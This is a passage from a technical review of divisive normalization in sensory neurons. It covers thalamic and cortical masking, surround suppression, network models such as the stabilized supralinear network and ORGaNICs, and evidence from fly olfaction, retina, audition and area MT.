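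In the other experiment, the team silenced V1 directly by using light to activate parvalbumin interneurons, which shut down the pyramidal neurons around them. They then recorded the excitatory current that still reached neurons in layer 4, where LGN fibres arrive. Most of this current came from the LGN. Across 16 neurons, the mean masking index was −0.23 with the cortex silenced and −0.22 with it active. In 11 of the 12 neurons with a clear effect, the mask changed the current in the same direction in both conditions. The masking persisted with V1 silenced, so a pool of V1 neurons can't have caused it.

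The feedforward model also explains why masks sometimes increase a response. A sharply tuned V1 neuron sums LGN signals along a whole row, which always includes places where the bars coincide and places where they cancel. Many mouse neurons are only weakly tuned and may draw most of their input from one spot. If that spot is at A in the example, the neuron responds more strongly to the plaid than to either grating alone, whereas if it is at B, the response nearly disappears. Shifting the mask sideways by half a cycle swaps the effects at A and B.

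When Barbera and colleagues moved the mask, the response changed significantly in 468 of 814 imaged neurons, and some neurons switched between suppression and facilitation. The same thing happened in the LGN, and the average plaid response there over all mask positions was 79% of the response to the grating alone. The effect of mask position could account for some of the neurons that seem to prefer plaids, since many experiments used only one position.

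Barbera and colleagues take the effect of the mask's position as evidence against a cortical mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than the silencing. The driving input of a weakly tuned neuron also depends on how the two gratings line up, and a normalization pool could divide that input afterwards. Adding the voltage responses to the two gratings, with one shifted in time to match the mask's position, predicted the size of the plaid responses well (correlation 0.82).

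### What the cortex adds

The main difficulty for a purely feedforward account is that saturation in the LGN can't explain the suppression caused by a mask shown to the other eye. Frank Sengpiel and Vasily Vorobyov studied this suppression in cats in 2005 and concluded that it arises in the cortex. It is fairly weak, so the cortex probably adds to a masking effect that is mostly present in its input.

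Wang, Palmigiano, Miller and Van Hooser measured the cortical part by stimulating ferret V1 directly. They mapped the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation, then activated selected columns with patterned light. If columns divide one another's responses, activating the orthogonal columns with light should have the same effect as showing an orthogonal mask.

In ferret V1, activating the orthogonal columns with light suppressed responses much less than showing a second grating did. When two gratings appeared together, the 23 recorded neurons gave about half the sum of their responses to each grating alone, whether they fired weakly or strongly. When light on the orthogonal columns replaced the second grating, weakly firing neurons gave nearly the full sum, and only strongly firing neurons fell well short of it. When light replaced both gratings, activating the orthogonal columns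 usually raised the response a little. These results indicate that ferret V1 normalizes its inputs, but too weakly across columns to account for cross-orientation suppression.

Light is an imperfect substitute for a grating because it activates every light-sensitive neuron in a column, including many that wouldn't have responded to the grating. In the ferrets, the activity also spread into neighbouring columns. It spread less when the team blocked excitatory synapses, which means much of the spread travelled through the cortex's own connections. A visual mask may activate a more specific set of neurons that suppress more effectively.

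Results from other species are mixed. *Feedforward Inhibition Allows Input Summation to Vary in Recurrent Cortical Networks* reports that mouse V1 neurons simply added optogenetic input to visual input, and suggests that normalization may depend partly on the thalamus. In macaque V1, however, activating excitatory neurons with light raised some responses and lowered others, and strong suppression followed when the light went off. *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation* attributes the suppression to inhibition that the excitatory neurons recruit.

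According to *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, silencing excitatory neurons at one site in monkey V1 had effects on surrounding columns that ranged from full suppression to full facilitation. Using a computer model, the paper attributed this variety to the same circuits that produce normalization. An experimenter who silences one group of neurons therefore can't assume that activity in the rest of the network stays the same.

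The clearest division within the cortex appeared over longer distances. In *Distal connectivity causes summation and division across mouse visual cortex*, Sato, Häusser and Carandini activated one part of V1 without a visual stimulus and without shining light on it. They made neurons in one hemisphere light-sensitive and aimed a laser at the ends of those neurons' axons in the other hemisphere, which triggered spikes that travelled backwards to the cell bodies. They then recorded from neurons elsewhere in V1 that respond to a distant part of the visual field.

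On a blank screen, the laser often increased the firing of these distant neurons. As the contrast of a local stimulus rose, the same laser pulse increasingly suppressed them. A version of the normalization equation captured both effects:

$$R=\frac{c^n+p\lambda}{c_{50}^{\,n}+c^n+q\lambda}$$

$c$ is the contrast of the local stimulus, $c_{50}$ is the semi-saturation constant, $\lambda$ is the laser strength, and $p$ and $q$ set how much the laser adds to the numerator and the denominator. With $n=2$, $c_{50}=20\%$, $p\lambda=100$ and $q\lambda=800$, the laser raises the response from 0 to 8% of the maximum on a blank screen but lowers it from 80% to 61% at 40% contrast. The equation explained 96% of the variance on average across 103 recording sites. At sites where the laser only suppressed responses, the team could set $p$ to zero and keep the same denominator. For recordings with two laser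 powers, the team needed to change only $\lambda$.

The good fit provides little evidence about the mechanism. In a follow-up, *An excitatory basis for divisive normalization in visual cortex*, Sato, Haider and colleagues (2016) recorded from inside mouse V1 neurons while stimulating distant ones. The recorded neurons received less excitation, which was surprising because normalization is traditionally explained by more inhibition. The stabilized supralinear network, a model in which neurons excite one another strongly and inhibition keeps their activity in check, can produce this reduction in excitation.

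Both this division and cross-orientation suppression reduce the excitation a neuron receives, but at different stages. A visual mask weakens the signal before it reaches the cortex. The laser activated cortical neurons directly, so the loss of excitation must have come from cortical connections or from circuits that the cortex controls.

### Suppression from the surround

Heeger had suggested that a single normalization pool might explain both cross-orientation and surround suppression. If it does, the two should have the same time course. Smith, Bair and Movshon compared their time courses in anaesthetized monkeys (*Dynamics of Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, 2006). They made gratings and masks appear and disappear in random order and measured when the firing of V1 neurons changed.

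A mask began to lower a neuron's firing after about 43 milliseconds on average. The response to the preferred grating took 50 milliseconds to begin, because a resting neuron needs time to reach its firing threshold. Interneurons would need that time too, so if they caused the suppression, it should take longer to start than to stop. But firing recovered 41 milliseconds after the mask disappeared, so the two delays were nearly equal. This fits a loss of excitation from the LGN. Smith and colleagues considered feedback from higher visual areas too slow to explain the suppression, but they could not exclude unusually fast interneurons within V1.

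In neurons tested with both kinds of stimulus, surround suppression began about 12 milliseconds later than cross-orientation suppression. It was also stronger, averaging 42% compared with 25%, and the strengths of the two kinds of suppression were not correlated across neurons. A single normalization pool with one set of weights could not explain the delay and could not easily explain the lack of correlation.

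The two kinds of suppression also differ in what triggers them. Surround suppression is strongest for particular orientations and bar widths, while masks suppress over a wide range of both, though Burg and colleagues found a mild orientation preference in macaque V1. Surround suppression also weakens after prolonged viewing, as cortical responses do. In 2005, Webb and colleagues proposed that it has two components, one arising in the LGN or the input layers of V1 and the other in connections within V1 or in feedback from higher areas.

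Experiments in mice have identified one type of cell involved in the cortical component of surround suppression. Most pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of V1 fire less when a stimulus spreads into the surround, but interneurons that contain the protein somatostatin fire more. They receive much of their excitation from axons that run sideways through V1, which would let them sum activity over a wide area. When experimenters interfered with these interneurons, surround suppression in pyramidal neurons weakened but did not vanish.

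Feedback also contributes to normalization. *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* reports that inactivating areas V2 and V3 in monkeys by cooling reduced surround suppression in V1. A normalization model best described the change as a narrowing of the pool. In *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, Zhu et al. studied a related effect, in which a V1 neuron's response to an edge depends on which side of the edge an object lies on. The effect was larger when more of the signal flow reached the input layers from the layers that receive feedback and sideways connections. Their result supports the cooling experiments but can't replace them, because they measured correlations between neurons and did not intervene.

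More inhibition doesn't always bring more suppression, even though somatostatin interneurons play a role in it. *Suppression and facilitation of human neural responses* reports that lorazepam, a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, weakened the suppression of motion perception that large moving patterns normally cause in people. GABA levels in visual cortex also showed no significant correlation with the strength of that suppression. Lorazepam reaches the whole brain, so it can't target a particular circuit, but the result is the opposite of what a simple inhibitory account predicts. Other experiments suggest that surround suppression, too, involves a reduction in excitation, perhaps after interneurons have briefly reduced activity in the local network.

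### A different divider in the fly

Blocking inhibition reduces normalization in the fruit fly. The fly's odour-sensing neurons send signals to a relay in the brain, where interneurons release GABA onto the ends of the incoming axons, which weakens each signal before it crosses the synapse. Shawn Olsen and Rachel Wilson found in 2008 that blocking the GABA receptors reduced the suppression caused by activity in other odour channels. Gabazine, which also blocks GABA receptors, had no such effect on masking in cat V1.

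The same equation therefore describes saturation in LGN neurons, reduced excitation within cortical networks, and GABA release onto incoming axons. Carandini and Heeger's definition of a canonical computation allows for different mechanisms, but the constants in the equation then have no fixed physical meaning. A semi-saturation constant fitted to responses to plaids may mostly describe the LGN, while one fitted to responses to large gratings also reflects interneurons and feedback. Even if a model puts masks and surrounds in the same denominator, there is no reason to expect a drug or adaptation to change both terms together.

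## Network models that produce division

Most of the circuits described so far have no part that performs a division. Neurons excite and inhibit one another, which adds to their inputs or subtracts from them. A feedback loop can turn subtraction into division, however. Suppose a neuron receives an input $z$ and inhibition subtracts $g$ times the neuron's own output $r$. The neuron settles where

$$r=z-gr,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{z}{1+g}$$

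With an input of 10, the output is 5 if $g$ is 1 and 2 if $g$ is 4. A fixed $g$ would scale every response by the same factor, so responses would still be proportional to contrast. For normalization, $g$ has to grow as the network becomes more active. Two families of models achieve this.

### The stabilized supralinear network

In the stabilized supralinear network, $g$ grows because each neuron's output rises faster than its input. Recordings from inside cat V1 neurons show that firing rate follows a power of the average voltage, with an exponent between 2 and 5. The curve has this shape because the average voltage stays below the firing threshold and random fluctuations trigger the spikes, more and more often as the average nears the threshold.

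Daniel Rubin, Stephen Van Hooser and Kenneth Miller applied the model to a range of findings from visual cortex in 2015. Ahmadian, Rubin and Miller (2012), in *Analysis of the stabilized supralinear network*, worked out its mathematics. The smallest version has one excitatory population with firing rate $r_E$ and one inhibitory population with firing rate $r_I$:

$$\tau_E\frac{dr_E}{dt}=-r_E+k\left[c+\psi\,(J_{EE}r_E-J_{EI}r_I)\right]_+^{\,n}$$

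$$\tau_I\frac{dr_I}{dt}=-r_I+k\left[c+\psi\,(J_{IE}r_E-J_{II}r_I)\right]_+^{\,n}$$

Both populations receive the same outside input $c$, which grows with contrast. The weights $J$ set how strongly each population affects itself and the other, $\psi$ scales all four weights together, and the plus sign means that negative totals count as zero. Each variable in the brackets is multiplied only by constants.

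Ahmadian and colleagues simulated a ring of neurons with different preferred orientations and showed that this two-population version closely reproduces its behaviour. They used $n=2$, $k=0.04$, $J_{EE}=2.5$, $J_{EI}=1.3$, $J_{IE}=2.4$ and $J_{II}=1.0$. For a single grating $\psi$ is 0.774. A second grating at right angles gives these neurons no outside input of their own, but it activates other neurons that connect to them. The two-population version represents this by raising $\psi$ to 1.024, which strengthens all recurrent connections by about a third. Solving the equations for the steady state gives these rates, in spikes per second:

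| Input $c$ | Excitatory, one grating | Inhibitory, one grating | Excitatory, two gratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 23.8 | 41.5 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 31.9 | 73.0 | 19.4 |

The response to one grating rises steeply and then levels off. The normalization equation with $\gamma=35$, $\sigma=14$ and $n=2.5$ gives 2.5, 10.5, 24.8 and 32.6, which are close to the response values except at the weakest input.

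The change occurs because the power curve gets steeper as firing rate increases. The effect of one neuron on another is the weight of the connection multiplied by the slope of the receiving neuron's curve. One extra spike per second in the excitatory population directly evokes about 0.3 more in the same population when the input is 2, and 2.6 more when the input is 10. At the higher input, activity would grow without limit if there were no inhibition. Inhibition prevents this if inhibitory feedback is strong enough, which here means that $J_{EI}J_{IE}$ exceeds $J_{EE}J_{II}$ (3.12 against 2.5), and if inhibitory neurons react quickly enough.

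As the input grows, recurrent input cancels a larger share of it. The remainder grows more slowly than the input, so responses sum sublinearly even though each neuron still raises its total input to a power. The input level at which this begins depends on the product $k\psi c^{\,n-1}$, so a network with stronger recurrent connections switches to sublinear summation at a lower contrast.

The effect of the second grating depends on the regime. It raises the excitatory rate by a quarter when the input is 5 and lowers it by a third when the input is 20. At the higher input, the neurons fire less even though their inhibition falls from 42 to just over 40 units, because their recurrent excitation falls further, from 46 to 40. Several groups have also found suppression without extra inhibition in V1. In *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex*, for example,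 voltage recordings showed no sign of strong inhibition when a larger stimulus suppressed a neuron.

The worked example assumes that the outside inputs from the two gratings simply add, which is not true in V1. The experiments with V1 silenced showed that much of the masking happens before the signal reaches V1. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge this and use the two gratings only to study how a cortical network would combine inputs. Surround suppression depends more on cortical connections, so it is a fairer test of the model in V1.

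### Predictions beyond the equation

The stabilized supralinear network differs most clearly from the normalization equation when stimuli are faint. In the network, a surround stimulus that provides no driving input to a neuron can raise its response to a faint centre stimulus and lower its response to a strong one. Polat and colleagues found this facilitation by the surround in cats, and the basic equation could not explain it.

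The network offers another explanation for responses that fall at high contrast. In the example, the response to one grating peaks at 35 spikes per second when the input is about 78, then declines. Such a decline occurs whenever inhibition of the excitatory population is strong compared with inhibition of the inhibitory one (with equal inputs, when $J_{EI}$ exceeds $J_{II}$). Sawada and Petrov's explanation requires the neuron to fire enough at rest, but the network's does not. Recording resting activity and high-contrast responses in the same neurons could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

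Surround suppression is harder to reproduce. In *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, Obeid and Miller (2025) modelled 8 by 8 millimetres of V1 as a sheet of 5,625 excitatory and 5,625 inhibitory units. They wanted the surround to reduce both the excitation and the inhibition that a neuron receives, as recordings show. The 2015 paper had reported that inhibition fell in a one-dimensional model. It had also presented a two-dimensional model without checking inhibition there, and Obeid and Miller found that inhibition rose in that model.

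Getting it to fall required very strong connections between neighbouring units. It also seemed to require that excitatory connections onto inhibitory units become stronger with distance, relative to those onto excitatory units. This is a prediction, because nobody has measured whether V1 is wired this way. Obeid and Miller call their conclusions about which settings matter tentative, because they could not search every combination.

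With suitable connections, their sheet also reproduced two effects that are hard to reproduce using a pool with fixed weights. First, suppression was strongest when the surround matched the orientation in the centre, even if the neuron preferred another orientation, though this result matched recordings only qualitatively. Second, when the centre contained a plaid, a surround with the orientation of one of its gratings mainly suppressed the response to that grating. The second effect persisted when the team removed some of the connections needed for the first, which is evidence against a proposal that both come from a single mechanism.

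A simulation like this can show that a circuit is able to produce an effect, and sometimes that a simpler circuit is not. It can't show that V1 uses that circuit, particularly when the modellers chose the connections to get the effect. Modellers can limit this choice by fitting the connections to recordings, as *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing* does for awake mice, with separate populations for excitatory neurons and three types of interneuron.

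### Heeger's recurrent circuit

In *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity*, Heeger and Zemlianova (2020) started from the normalization equation and looked for a network that would settle at exactly the response the equation gives. The resulting circuit belongs to a family called ORGaNICs (oscillatory recurrent gated neural integrator circuits). Its main neurons amplify their own activity through recurrent connections, and a second group, the modulator cells, reduces this amplification as activity rises.

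Morone, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization*, give a version with one main neuron of voltage $y$ and one modulator $a$. Written with the modulator acting through its square root, it is

$$\tau_y\frac{dy}{dt}=-y+z+(1-\sqrt{a})\,y,\qquad \tau_a\frac{da}{dt}=-a+\sigma^2+y^2a$$

where $z$ is the driving input and $y^2$ is the firing rate. At the steady state both derivatives are zero. The first equation then gives $y=z/\sqrt{a}$. Putting this into the second gives $a=\sigma^2+z^2$, so the firing rate is

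$$y^2=\frac{z^2}{\sigma^2+z^2}$$

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2, although the circuit contains no division. The modulator multiplies the recurrent input rather than subtracting from it. With $\sigma=20\%$, the circuit amplifies the input 4.5 times at 10% contrast, 2.2 times at 40% and 1.2 times at 80%, so its output levels off as in the equation. If the modulator sums over many main neurons, the denominator includes all their inputs, and the circuit also reproduces suppression by a mask.

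The full model has two kinds of modulator cell and allows any set of pool weights that are not negative. It also predicts how fast neurons respond. Recurrent amplification takes time to build up, so weak stimuli should produce slow responses. If $G$ is the factor by which the circuit multiplies the squared input, the time constant is

$$\tau=\tau_v\,\frac{1+b_0}{b_0}\,\sqrt{G},\qquad G=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+c_t^2+\beta c_m^2}$$

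Here $\tau_v$ is the neuron's own time constant, $b_0$ sets the gain of the outside input, $c_t$ and $c_m$ are the contrasts of the grating and the mask, and $\beta$ is the mask's weight in the pool. With the values used in the simulations ($\tau_v=1$ millisecond, $b_0=0.2$, $\sigma=10\%$), $\tau$ falls from 60 milliseconds for a blank screen to 6 milliseconds at full contrast. Responses to strong stimuli therefore come earlier and follow faster gratings, as in the leaky-membrane model of 1997. In this model, however, the change in $\tau$ comes from the network, so the neuron's conductance does not have to rise.

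### Stability and gamma oscillations

Strong recurrent excitation makes a network hard to keep stable, but the two-cell circuit always returns to its steady state after a small disturbance, whatever its time constants. The same has been proved for larger circuits in which each main neuron amplifies only itself.

Morone and colleagues added random connections among the main neurons. A comparable linear network becomes unstable as soon as such connections are added on top of full self-amplification. The normalizing network remained stable with much stronger ones, and the limit on its recurrent weights was more than twice that of the linear network. Averaged over many random networks, responses still followed the normalization equation, but single neurons deviated more from it as the connections grew stronger. Once the typical deviation was as large as the response, the network also became very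 slow to settle, a known warning sign of instability. The network reached this point soonest with weak stimuli, because they engage the modulator least.

When the full model of Heeger and Zemlianova loses its steady state, it produces gamma oscillations. In simulations with fast modulator cells, large high-contrast gratings evoked rhythms of roughly 40 to 50 Hz. The rhythms were stronger for larger gratings and weaker for plaids, as in recordings from V1. Heeger and Zemlianova designed the circuit to normalize and got the oscillations as a by-product, so this match with the recordings is better evidence for the model than another good fit to a contrast curve. A simpler variant with one kind of modulator cell gives the same steady responses, but its guaranteed stability prevents sustained oscillations, so they ruled it out as a model of V1.

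The simulations only partly match the measurements. The simulated rhythm speeds up as a grating grows, while the measured one slows down, although adding another source of wide-ranging excitation may fix this. Without noise, the simulated oscillations appear abruptly above 50% contrast, whereas gamma activity in the brain changes gradually. The biggest problem is that the simulated neurons have time constants of 1 to 2 milliseconds, about a tenth of the measured values, and realistic values would make both the responses and the rhythms too slow. The simulations also left out the normalization that V1 inherits from the LGN.

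Gamma rhythms do not favour this model over its rival either. *The stabilized supralinear network accounts for the contrast dependence* (Holt, Miller and Ahmadian, 2024) shows that the rival network also produces a gamma rhythm whose frequency rises with contrast.

### Several areas at once

In 2026, Asit Pal, Shivang Rawat, David Heeger and Stefano Martiniani extended ORGaNICs to brain areas that send signals to each other. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes a model V1 connected to a model V2, each with 72 neurons of each of four types. When the gains are balanced and each neuron amplifies only itself, both areas follow the normalization equation exactly, with V1's output as V2's driving input.

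V2 normalizes responses that V1 has already normalized and that have begun to level off, so it should reach half its maximum response at a lower contrast than V1. Published recordings match this prediction. In the model, stronger feedback from V2 shifts the contrast-response curves of both areas towards lower contrasts but hardly changes their maximum.

The model also reproduces several features of the rhythms in macaque V1 and V2, all with one set of parameters not fitted to the data. The gamma peak moves to higher frequencies as contrast rises and is largest at around 40% contrast. The rhythms of the two areas match most closely at similar frequencies. Removing normalization from the model eliminates these peaks.

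In the model, as in recordings, a few patterns of V1 activity are enough to predict the fluctuations in V2, while predicting those of other V1 neurons takes more patterns. In a version with three areas, V1 shares more of its activity with whichever higher area sends it stronger feedback. Pal and colleagues suggest that attention could direct signals to one area or another in this way. The model's neurons differ in preferred orientation but all respond to the same part of the scene, so the model can't yet be compared with the experiment in which cooling V2 and V3 weakened surround suppression.

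The editors of *eLife*, which published the paper, called the study important and its evidence solid. They also noted that the comparisons with data remain qualitative and that the mathematics relies on a linear approximation the team did not check against full simulations. In the model, feedback is instantaneous and the time constants are still unrealistically short, and nobody has identified how a cell would carry out one of the multiplications.

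Three of the four authors declare interests. Heeger is co-founder and chief scientific officer of The Sequel Institute, which has licensed intellectual property related to ORGaNICs from New York University. Rawat works there, and Martiniani consults for it. Anyone can check the mathematics, so these interests are not a reason to reject it, but they make tests by other groups more valuable.

### Why some neurons normalize more than others

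Both kinds of model usually describe a typical neuron, although real neurons range from nearly full summation to averaging. Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026) studied this range in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, using a simulation of individual spikes. The simulation's first layer represents V1, and its second represents a higher area, V4 or MT. The team presented two small gratings at right angles in different places, separately and together. They added a neuron's responses to each grating alone and divided the sum by its response to the pair, so an index of 1 means summation and 2 means averaging. Most model neurons fell between 1 and 2, about the same range as neurons they had recorded in macaque V4 and MT.

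To find out why the model neurons differed, Song and colleagues calculated the same index for each neuron's input currents. Across 8,663 neurons, the index for firing rate correlated strongly with the index for recurrent inhibition ($r=-0.70$) but only weakly with those for excitation from V1 (0.19) and from the same layer (0.22). The negative sign means that the neurons with the strongest normalization received relatively more inhibition when both gratings appeared. This can be consistent with the finding that suppressed neurons lose inhibition, if inhibition falls in all neurons when a second stimulus appears but falls least in those that normalize most.

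The correlation explains the differences between neurons but not the average index of about 1.5, which follows from the model's inputs. The model's V1 neurons fire at 5 spikes per second without a stimulus and 10 with one. Each grating alone therefore supplies 10 + 5, or 15, and the two together supply 10 + 10, or 20. The two separate inputs add up to 30, so the ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. Most of the average sublinearity comes from counting the resting activity twice, which doesn't require division.

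The model does reproduce one experimental finding beyond firing rates. When the same stimulus is repeated, pairs of neurons with similar normalization strength tend to fluctuate together more than dissimilar pairs, both in the model and in recordings from macaque V1, V4 and MT. This holds even among pairs with equally similar tuning. Networks with weak recurrent connections barely showed the pattern. Still, the value of −0.70 describes simulated currents, and confirming it would require measuring inhibition inside real neurons while both stimuli are on the screen.

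### Less variability under strong drive

Much of the trial-to-trial variation in a neuron's response is shared with other neurons. Across the cortex, shared variability drops soon after a stimulus appears, an effect called variability quenching. Robbe Goris and colleagues argued in a 2024 review that V1 responses often become less variable under the conditions that make them sublinear, and that the two effects may have a common origin.

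*The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* explains that in the stabilized supralinear network, a stronger stimulus strengthens the effective connections, which shifts the balance from amplifying fluctuations to suppressing them. In the two-population example, a slow fluctuation of 1 unit in the input to both populations changes the excitatory rate by about 2.3 spikes per second when the input is 10, and by 0.2 when it is 40.

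Any response curve that levels off, including that of the original equation, will similarly reduce noise that enters before the division. Quenching alone is therefore weak evidence for a particular circuit. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* makes the stronger claim that the network accounts for which neurons become less variable and how quickly. Rival theories, in which activity is chaotic or jumps between several stable states, do not account for these details.

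### Telling the models apart

The two models make the same predictions about much of what experimenters usually measure. Both produce saturation and suppression, can generate gamma rhythms, and allow recurrent excitation and inhibition to fall together during surround suppression.

| | Stabilized supralinear network | ORGaNICs |
|---|---|---|
| How inhibition acts | Subtracts from the input | Scales down recurrent input |
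| Response to a constant stimulus | Resembles the normalization equation over part of the range | Equals the equation in the exact version |
| Faint stimulus outside the centre | Can raise the response | Can only lower it in the exact version |
| Without the power curve | Response is proportional to contrast | Response still levels off |

The test for surround facilitation at low contrast is the easiest of these to run. Experimenters would first need to map the receptive field carefully to avoid mistaking its insensitive edges for the surround.

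Timing may distinguish the models more sharply. When experimenters abruptly silence the thalamus in mice, activity in V1 decays with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds. The network of Obeid and Miller reproduces this despite its strong recurrent excitation. In the simulations of Heeger and Zemlianova, activity decays with a time constant of about 60 milliseconds after a stimulus disappears. Their formula implies that, with no stimulus, the time constant is at least $\tau_v/\sigma$, where $\tau_v$ is the neuron's own time constant. With $\sigma=10\%$, this minimum is ten times $\tau_v$, so activity would decay even more slowly in neurons with longer, more realistic time constants. A larger $\sigma$ would narrow the gap, and the published values were not fitted to mice. Measuring $\sigma$ from a neuron's contrast curve, and then the decay of the same neuron's activity after silencing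 the thalamus, would test the formula directly.

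## Recordings outside primary visual cortex

Outside V1, a good test of normalization requires one stimulus that excites the recorded neuron, another that excites only the rest of its pool, and a measurement of the neuron's input. Few brain areas allow all three, but the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell in the fruit fly brain, does.

### Smell in the fruit fly

Each odour-sensing neuron in the fly's antenna has one type of receptor. All the neurons with the same receptor send their axons to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of synapses in the antennal lobe, where they excite projection neurons that carry the signal deeper into the brain. Each projection neuron gets direct input from a single glomerulus, while interneurons bring it signals from the others. The direct input therefore corresponds to the numerator of the normalization equation, and the signals from interneurons correspond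 to the denominator. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010) controlled these two inputs separately in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*.

They used "private" odours that activate only one receptor type, and a "public" odour, pentyl acetate, that activates many types but not the ones feeding the two glomeruli they studied in detail (VM7 and DL5). They mixed the two kinds of odour at different strengths and recorded from both the sensing neurons and the projection neurons. The firing rate $P$ of a projection neuron followed

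$$P=P_{\max}\,\frac{r^{1.5}}{\sigma^{1.5}+r^{1.5}+s^{1.5}},\qquad s=mT$$

Here $r$ is the firing rate of the sensing neurons that drive the projection neuron, and $T$ is the total activity of all the sensing neurons. The team estimated $T$ from a field potential in the antenna. The constant $m$ measures how sensitive a glomerulus is to $T$.

Suppose $P_{\max}$ is 160 spikes per second, $\sigma$ is 10 and the public odour sets $s$ to 20. If the sensing neurons fire at 10 spikes per second, the public odour cuts the projection neuron's rate from 80 to 33. If they fire at 100, it cuts the rate only from 155 to 143. A mechanism that scaled the neuron's output would reduce the rate by the same fraction in both cases. Olsen and colleagues tested such a model and two subtractive models, and all three fit the data less well than the normalization equation.

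They then predicted responses to odours not used in the fitting, keeping the constants fixed and measuring only $r$ and $T$ for each new odour. The equation explained 95% of the variance in VM7 and 88% in DL5. The suppression again depended on GABA. Strongly activating just one other receptor type barely suppressed VM7, as expected if the pool sums weak contributions from many glomeruli.

Some of the saturation has causes other than the pool. The response to a private odour alone also levelled off, which Olsen and colleagues attribute to synapses that weaken with use and to the short recovery a neuron needs after each spike. *Short-Term Plasticity Regulates Both Divisive Normalization and Adaptive Responses* proposes that changes in synaptic strength also help produce the division itself.

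Projection neurons send signals to the mushroom body, where flies form memories of odours. In *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) found that a single large inhibitory neuron normalizes activity in the mushroom body.

The evidence from another part of the fly brain is much weaker. In *How the fly holds a single goal*, Nanni and Lee (2026) studied a map of the synapses around 85 neurons that represent the direction a fly intends to walk. Four other cells contact all 85 and would inhibit them about equally. In simulations, these four cells scaled the activity of the 85 without eliminating the weaker of two competing goals. But Nanni and Lee made no recordings, and they relied on a computer classifier, with a confidence of about 0.79, to infer that the four cells are inhibitory. They propose silencing the four cells while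 imaging the others, which would be a direct test.

### Light and sound

The equation also describes how light-sensitive cells adapt to brightness. In a turtle's cone cell, the response to a light of intensity $I$ on a background of intensity $I_b$ is close to

$$R=\gamma\,\frac{I}{\sigma+I+I_b}$$

If $\sigma$ is negligible, a light of 150 units on a background of 100 gives 60% of the maximum response, and so does a light of 1,500 on a background of 1,000. The cone therefore responds to contrast, whatever the overall brightness. But much of this adaptation takes place inside the cone, without a pool of other neurons, so it counts as normalization only if the pool can be an average of recent light.

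LGN neurons are a closer match to V1. Bonin, Mante and Carandini reported in 2005 that in cats, responses to a large grating levelled off as contrast rose, while responses to a small one kept rising. A denominator based on contrast over a wide region around the receptive field can explain this difference. A ceiling on firing rate can't, because the large grating evoked fewer spikes than the small one.

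Shahidi, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-based models of suppression in retinal ganglion cells*, compared division with alternatives on a much larger scale. They recorded from 1,312 ganglion cells, the neurons that send the retina's output to the brain, in retinas from axolotls (a type of salamander), mice and marmosets, while the light over the whole retina flickered at random. They fitted one model without suppression and three with suppression, which was subtractive in one, divisive in another, and produced by feedback from the cell's own spikes in the third.

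Subtraction predicted held-out responses best in 46% of the cells, division in 42% and feedback in 12%. In mice and marmosets, division did slightly better overall. It also generalized best when the contrast and speed of the flicker changed. Subtraction was most clearly better in slow axolotl cells, which sometimes fire when suppression eases even though their excitation is flat and close to zero. Subtraction can reproduce this, but division has almost nothing to scale when excitation is that weak.

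These results weaken the case for division as a general rule in the retina. But they don't test the normalization pool, because the models derived both excitation and suppression from the same flickering light. An experiment with separate lights in the centre and surround could test it.

In hearing, the counterpart of visual contrast is how widely the loudness at each sound frequency varies around its average. Rabinowitz, Willmore, Schnupp and King (2011) played rapid sequences of random chords to ferrets while recording from auditory cortex. Neurons became less sensitive when loudness varied widely. This change took roughly a tenth of a second and only partly compensated for the extra variation. With full compensation, doubling the contrast would halve the sensitivity. Compensation in the normalization equation is also partial whenever the constant in the denominator is not negligible.

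A neuron's sensitivity depended mainly on contrast near the sound frequency it responded to best, and less on contrast at distant frequencies. In V1 research, this is called a tuned pool. The stimuli varied the whole soundscape, which changed the neuron's direct input and the activity of its pool together, so this test is less direct than the one in the fly.

### Motion in area MT

Receptive fields in MT can be ten times as wide as those in V1, so experimenters can place two moving patterns inside one field. Zayyad and colleagues put the median normalization index in macaque MT at about 0.2, which means the response to two stimuli together is about 67% of the sum of the responses to each alone. Their own electrode recordings from mouse V1 gave 0.13, or 77% of the sum.

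Values vary widely around these medians, both between neurons and within a single neuron when the stimuli change. Modellers usually account for this variation by giving each neuron its own pool weights. Cherian (2026), in *Divisive Normalization in Monkey Middle Temporal Cortex*, traces much of it to where the stimuli fall within the receptive field. Normalization was stronger when the stimuli fell on the more sensitive parts.

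Cherian concludes that a neuron's response is an average of the responses to all its inputs, weighted by their intensity. For two stimuli this can be written as

$$R=\frac{I_0r_0+I_1r_1+I_2r_2}{I_0+I_1+I_2}$$

where each $r$ is the rate that an input would produce by itself at unlimited intensity, and each $I$ combines the strength of an input with the field's sensitivity at its location. The terms $I_0$ and $r_0$ stand for inputs the experimenter doesn't control, including spontaneous activity.

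A hypothetical neuron has $I_0=20$ and a resting rate of 10 spikes per second. A pattern moving in its preferred direction, with $I_1=40$ and $r_1=100$, evokes 70 spikes per second when shown alone. Adding a pattern that moves in the opposite direction, with $I_2=40$ and $r_2=0$, lowers the rate to 42. If the second pattern moves to a spot with a quarter of the sensitivity, $I_2$ falls to 10 and the rate is 60. The pool weights appear to differ between the two cases, even though the neuron is unchanged.

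In this version, $I_0$ replaces the semi-saturation constant. Spontaneous activity then contributes to the denominator like any other input, so normalization occurs even when the screen is blank. This simplifies the model, but nobody can measure all the unknown inputs, so Sawada and Petrov's rule of fixed constants must also apply to $I_0$.

### Two senses at once

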